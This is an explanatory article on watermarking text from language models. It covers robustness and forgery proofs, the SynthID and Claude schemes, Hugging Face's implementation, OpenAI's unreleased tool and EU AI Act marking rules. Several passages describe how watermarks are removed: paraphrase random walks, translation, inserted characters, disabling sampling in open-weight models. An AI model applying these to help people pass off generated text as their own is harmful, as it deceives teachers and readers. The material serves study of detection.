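Many proofs of robustness cover a single answer, but real users ask follow-up questions and combine the replies. A scheme is adaptively robust if no efficient user, after any number of queries, can produce text that stays close to the model's answers but escapes detection. In *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) proved that the undetectable scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir has this property when closeness is defined by the unbroken stretches of the answers that remain. They then used the scheme to build a watermark that can trace longer passages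 to an individual user or a group working together.

Soundness protects only text written independently of the key, so it does not rule out forgery. A forger may have studied thousands of marked answers, as in the spoofing attacks on the green-list watermark. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) defines a stronger property. In an unforgeable scheme, no efficient attacker who can query the model can produce text that carries the watermark but is far from every answer they received. This could also protect honest writers, who may pick up patterns from marked text as it becomes more common.

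An ordinary signature fails if a single character changes, so a watermark that relies on one is not robust to editing. Lin and colleagues designed signatures that remain valid for messages close to the signed one, using a hash function that makes it possible to tell whether two texts are similar from their hashes. Their scheme is the first undetectable one that is robust, unforgeable and recoverable when the changes are substitutions. Recoverable means that the detector can reconstruct the passage that someone copied and altered, so a teacher could compare it with the student's version. The guarantee does not cover inserted or deleted words, which are among the most common edits.

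### Why no watermark can resist every attacker

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions. A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove without a significant loss of quality. The proof assumes that the attacker can do two things:

- judge whether a new text answers the prompt as well as the original did;
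- make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality and that, over many steps, can lead to a wide range of good answers.

The attacker changes a few words, keeps the new version if it is no worse, and repeats. A detector with few false positives can flag only a small share of all possible good answers, so a long enough random walk among them almost certainly ends at an unmarked one. The attacker does not need to have the key or know which scheme the company uses. The meaning can also change, since a cheating student only needs another essay that would get the same grade.

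In a test on news passages, this attack reduced the green-list watermark's average z-score from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4 preferred the original texts only slightly.

Critics of the result question how many attackers meet its assumptions. Christ and colleagues call the assumption about rephrasing strong. Aaronson told Axios, in *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), that most academic cheaters are "pretty low effort, otherwise they'd do the work". Zhang and colleagues accept that a weaker watermark can make cheating and misinformation less convenient and help companies keep AI text out of training data.

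The argument that most people won't bother to remove a watermark is more convincing than the argument that they can't. Zhang and colleagues expected their assumptions to become easier to meet as models improved, and a capable model can now both rewrite a passage and judge the result. But anyone with a good unmarked model could simply have it write the essay. A watermark is therefore most useful against people who copy an answer and change little.

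Aaronson wrote in *Theory and AI Alignment* that the interesting open question is marking the ideas in a text, so that the signal survives translation and paraphrase. The impossibility result would still apply to such a watermark, because the attack can change the ideas too.

### How far the schemes share one design

Many of these methods choose words in closely related ways. In *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) give every token a pseudorandom score and look for the token probabilities that maximize the average score while keeping distortion of the text within a set limit. Those probabilities depend on how they define distortion.

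If the limit on distortion applies at every step, and green tokens score 1 and red tokens 0, the best solution is to add a constant to the green logits, which is exactly the Maryland rule. Distortion here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. If the probabilities only have to match the model's on average over the scores, a different choice of scores yields Aaronson's rule, which Kuditipudi and colleagues also used in one version of their scheme. Google's SynthID follows from a third measure of distortion, applied repeatedly.

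Using this framework, Gloaguen and colleagues also proved that the best schemes with only an average limit must be deterministic, so the same prompt always gives the same text. These schemes preserve quality better and have a stronger signal, but they offer very little variety. Schemes with a limit at every step tend to keep the variety but lose some quality.

However, the framework takes the method of generating scores and the detector as given, and much of what distinguishes the cryptographic schemes is in those two parts. Christ, Gunn and Zamir changed when and how the software picks its seed, and Fairoze and colleagues made the detector check a signature. The security guarantees differ even though the word-choice rules are largely variants of one design.

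| Scheme | Effect on text | Who can detect it | Robustness | Practical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list | Measurable shift towards green words | Anyone in public mode; otherwise the key holder | Each changed word affects at most two tokens | Very low |
| Aaronson | None in a single answer; repeated contexts give repeated choices | Key holder | Survives small local edits | Low, but little variety |
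| Undetectable (Christ and colleagues) | None that an efficient test can find without the key | Key holder | Needs an unbroken stretch with enough entropy | Detector must try many seeds |
| Publicly detectable (Fairoze and colleagues) | None that an efficient test can find without the public key | Anyone with the public key | Limited, because edits can break the signature | Repeated sampling and long texts |

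## Has the watermark influenced laws and products?

The Maryland watermark has clearly influenced open-source software and later research, but it has no documented link to the watermarks in the leading chatbots. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude use a different method, which Anthropic traces to Scott Aaronson's 2022 proposal. European law now requires AI companies to mark generated text but lets them choose the method.

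### Reception and open-source use

The press covered the paper within days of its release in January 2023, and in February the *New York Times* ran an illustrated explanation of how such a watermark could work in ChatGPT. The paper won the Outstanding Paper Award that summer. The team also released code that works with Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running language models.

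In 2023, Hugging Face added the watermark to Text Generation Inference, its program for serving models, and named the Maryland paper as the source. In 2024, it built a version into Transformers, with documentation that refers to the group's follow-up study. The default settings in Transformers are γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the same as in the paper's opening example. This is the clearest case of a product taking the method directly from the research, since Hugging Face implemented the green-list rule and credited the people who devised it.

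Some defaults in the 2024 release are less strict than the original advice. The detector flags a text at z > 3, which in theory means about 135 false positives per 100,000 human texts, compared with 3 at z > 4. By default it also counts repeated word pairs, though these caused many of the false alarms in the Wikipedia tests by Fernandez and colleagues. The default key is in the public code, so anyone can work out the green lists unless the operator changes the key. Developers must turn the watermark on themselves, so its inclusion in the library does not show how many use it.

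### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

OpenAI had a text watermark before most of its competitors but did not add it to ChatGPT. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that the tool had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective when it had enough text. In a company survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the product less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

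OpenAI publicly gave two reasons that month. People could get around the watermark by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking the model to put a special character between words and then deleting it. The company also worried that a watermark would stigmatise people who use AI to write in English as a second language.

The tool grew out of Aaronson's earlier scheme, so neither it nor the decision to withhold it is evidence of the Maryland paper's influence.

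By the end of July 2026, OpenAI had signed the provider section of the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, according to the European Commission (2026). The code calls for a watermark in longer texts, a measure OpenAI declined to take voluntarily in 2024.

### Google's SynthID

Google introduced its SynthID text watermark in the Gemini app in May 2024 and described it in *Nature* that October. The method, called tournament sampling, makes candidate words compete:

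1. The software draws several candidates for the next token from the model's own probabilities. The same token can come up more than once.
2. A function that uses a secret key and the last few tokens gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1.
3. The candidates meet in pairs. The higher score wins, and a random draw settles ties.
4. The winners meet again with new scores, round after round, until one token is left.

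Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.9 and "grey" a probability of 0.1, and the tournament has one round with two candidates. The two candidates are different words 18% of the time. If "overcast" has the higher score, it appears 99% of the time. If "grey" has the higher score, "overcast" still appears 81% of the time, and with equal scores it appears 90% of the time. Averaged over all possible scores, the probability of "overcast" is still 0.9.

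The green-list rule does not keep this balance. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, "overcast" appears about 98% of the time when only it is green and 55% when only "grey" is. Its average probability falls to about 83%. The rule makes "grey", the less likely word, more common overall, while the tournament affects when each word appears but not how often.

SynthID's detector recalculates the scores and checks whether the chosen tokens scored higher than chance would predict. Google's paper compared SynthID with other methods, including the green-list method, which it called Soft Red List, and reported that SynthID had better detection at similar text quality. This use as a benchmark is weaker evidence of the Maryland paper's influence than Hugging Face's direct use of the method.

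### Anthropic's watermark for Claude

Anthropic is more explicit about the origins of its watermark. Its announcement, *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026), calls the watermark a version of SynthID-Text and places it in a family of methods that go back to Aaronson, but does not mention the Maryland paper. Gloaguen and colleagues derived both the green-list rule and SynthID from one mathematical framework, which shows that the methods are similar but does not show whether one influenced the other.

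The company reports that its internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's writing, though it gives no figures. It also cites Google's experiment, in which Gemini users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between watermarked and unmarked answers.

Anthropic has disclosed the general method behind its watermark but keeps the key secret. It has not published the detector's threshold, its error rates or how much text it needs, so outsiders cannot yet compare the detector's accuracy with the published results for the green-list method. The company says the watermark carries no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation.

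By early December 2026, Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed watermarked models as old as Claude Opus 3. The watermark applies worldwide, including when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For six older models, it may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

Anyone can check the signed label that Claude attaches to image files, but the text detector is in private preview. Eligible users include regulators, journalists, researchers, educational organisations and some companies that need to check their own output. The list does not mention individual students, so a university could test an essay and accuse a student who has no way to repeat the test. Miers criticised a similar situation with OpenAI's classifier.

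### What European law requires

Anthropic says it is watermarking text to comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the systems' output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The rule covers text as well as images, audio and video. It took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, but systems already on the market had until 2 December. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

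The law requires a solution that is effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other companies' systems, as far as technically feasible, but it does not prescribe watermarks. A separate code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, sets out specific measures for meeting these requirements. Signing it is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts the code as a way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign have to show regulators that their own approach is adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral.

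For most kinds of content, the EU's AI transparency code of practice calls for at least two layers of marking, such as a watermark and signed metadata (information stored alongside the content in a file). Plain text cannot carry metadata, so one layer is enough. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), companies must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, and shorter text is exempt. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) gives the same threshold.

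The exemption is consistent with research on short texts, but it leaves many emails and social media posts unmarked. Garina notes that no benchmarks are widely accepted yet, so companies will at first judge their watermarks by their own tests.

Companies must also provide a detector, normally for free. By 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detectors work together. They could do this with a shared service that forwards each query to the right detector, or with a public signal in the content that shows which detector to use. The news-industry standards body IPTC (2026) points out that fact-checkers currently have to try each company's tool in turn.

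The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which interpret Article 50, state that a company must make detection available to people who may be exposed to the content. Yet the code suggests limiting text detectors to verified expert users, according to PLMJ's *The transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Restricting access makes evasion harder, but it also excludes most of the readers the law is meant to help.

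The European Commission's guidelines (2026) exclude source code, very short outputs, grammar correction and translation from the duty to mark, but include summaries and rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. Companies therefore do not have to mark code, on which watermarks work poorly. Under the Act, students who use AI for homework do not have to label it, but the company behind the chatbot still has to mark the text.

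None of this shows a link to the Maryland research. The guidelines' chapter on marking cites legislation but names no particular text watermark. A company could in principle use the green-list method to comply if it met the four requirements.

### American rules

The American policies that come closest to requiring a text watermark do not cover text. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House on marking AI content, but the detailed version covers only audio and visual material. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to embed a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool.

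American users nevertheless receive watermarked text from Claude, because Anthropic has no lasting way to limit the watermark to Europe. The European rule therefore applies, in effect, to Claude's users worldwide.

### The 2026 debate

Much of the criticism after Anthropic's announcement was about people who use AI for small jobs. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press release written by a person could end up with an AI signature if Claude tidied or translated it. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objected that Claude marks proofread text, which the Act exempts, while a publisher can run an article written entirely by AI without a label.

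The second half of Stan's objection concerns a separate rule, Article 50(4), which requires publishers to visibly label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Text that meets this exception needs no visible label but may still contain a watermark that software can detect.

On proofreading, Anthropic replies that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses. If Claude corrects a few commas and spellings, nearly all the words are still the writer's, and the text will probably contain too few of Claude's words for the detector to find the mark. This reply is convincing for light corrections but does not address translation, where Claude chooses every word and the whole text carries the mark. The EU guidelines exempt translation from the duty to mark, but the exemption does not forbid marking.

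The watermark is only loosely related to who came up with the ideas in a text. If a researcher writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, the English text will be strongly marked even though every idea is the researcher's own, while an essay that a student writes from Claude's outline carries no mark. Anthropic accepts that the detector cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A school that treats a positive result as proof of cheating would risk the kind of stigma that OpenAI described in 2024, especially for people working in a second language.

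An employer or a teacher who takes a negative result as proof of human authorship can also be wrong. Claude's detector cannot recognise text from another company's model, which uses a different key and perhaps a different method. It may also miss passages that are short, heavily edited, or written by Claude before the watermark was introduced. Connecting the companies' detectors in 2027 will help it recognise text from other companies' models, but only from those that watermark their text.

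Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leave the largest gap. The European Commission's guidelines apply Article 50 to complete AI systems even if they are open source. They exempt a freely licensed model that is only a component of a system, but encourage its developer to build in marking. The green-list method and SynthID both act when software picks the next token. Someone who runs the model on their own computer controls that software, so they can turn the watermark off even if the developer built it in. The law can still reach a business that offers the model to the public as a chatbot, but in practice it can do little to stop a private user who wants unmarked text.

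Another complaint was that watermarks make AI writing worse. Experts rejected this claim, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. Their position is easier to defend for Claude's watermark than for the Maryland one, which measurably reduced text quality at high values of δ.
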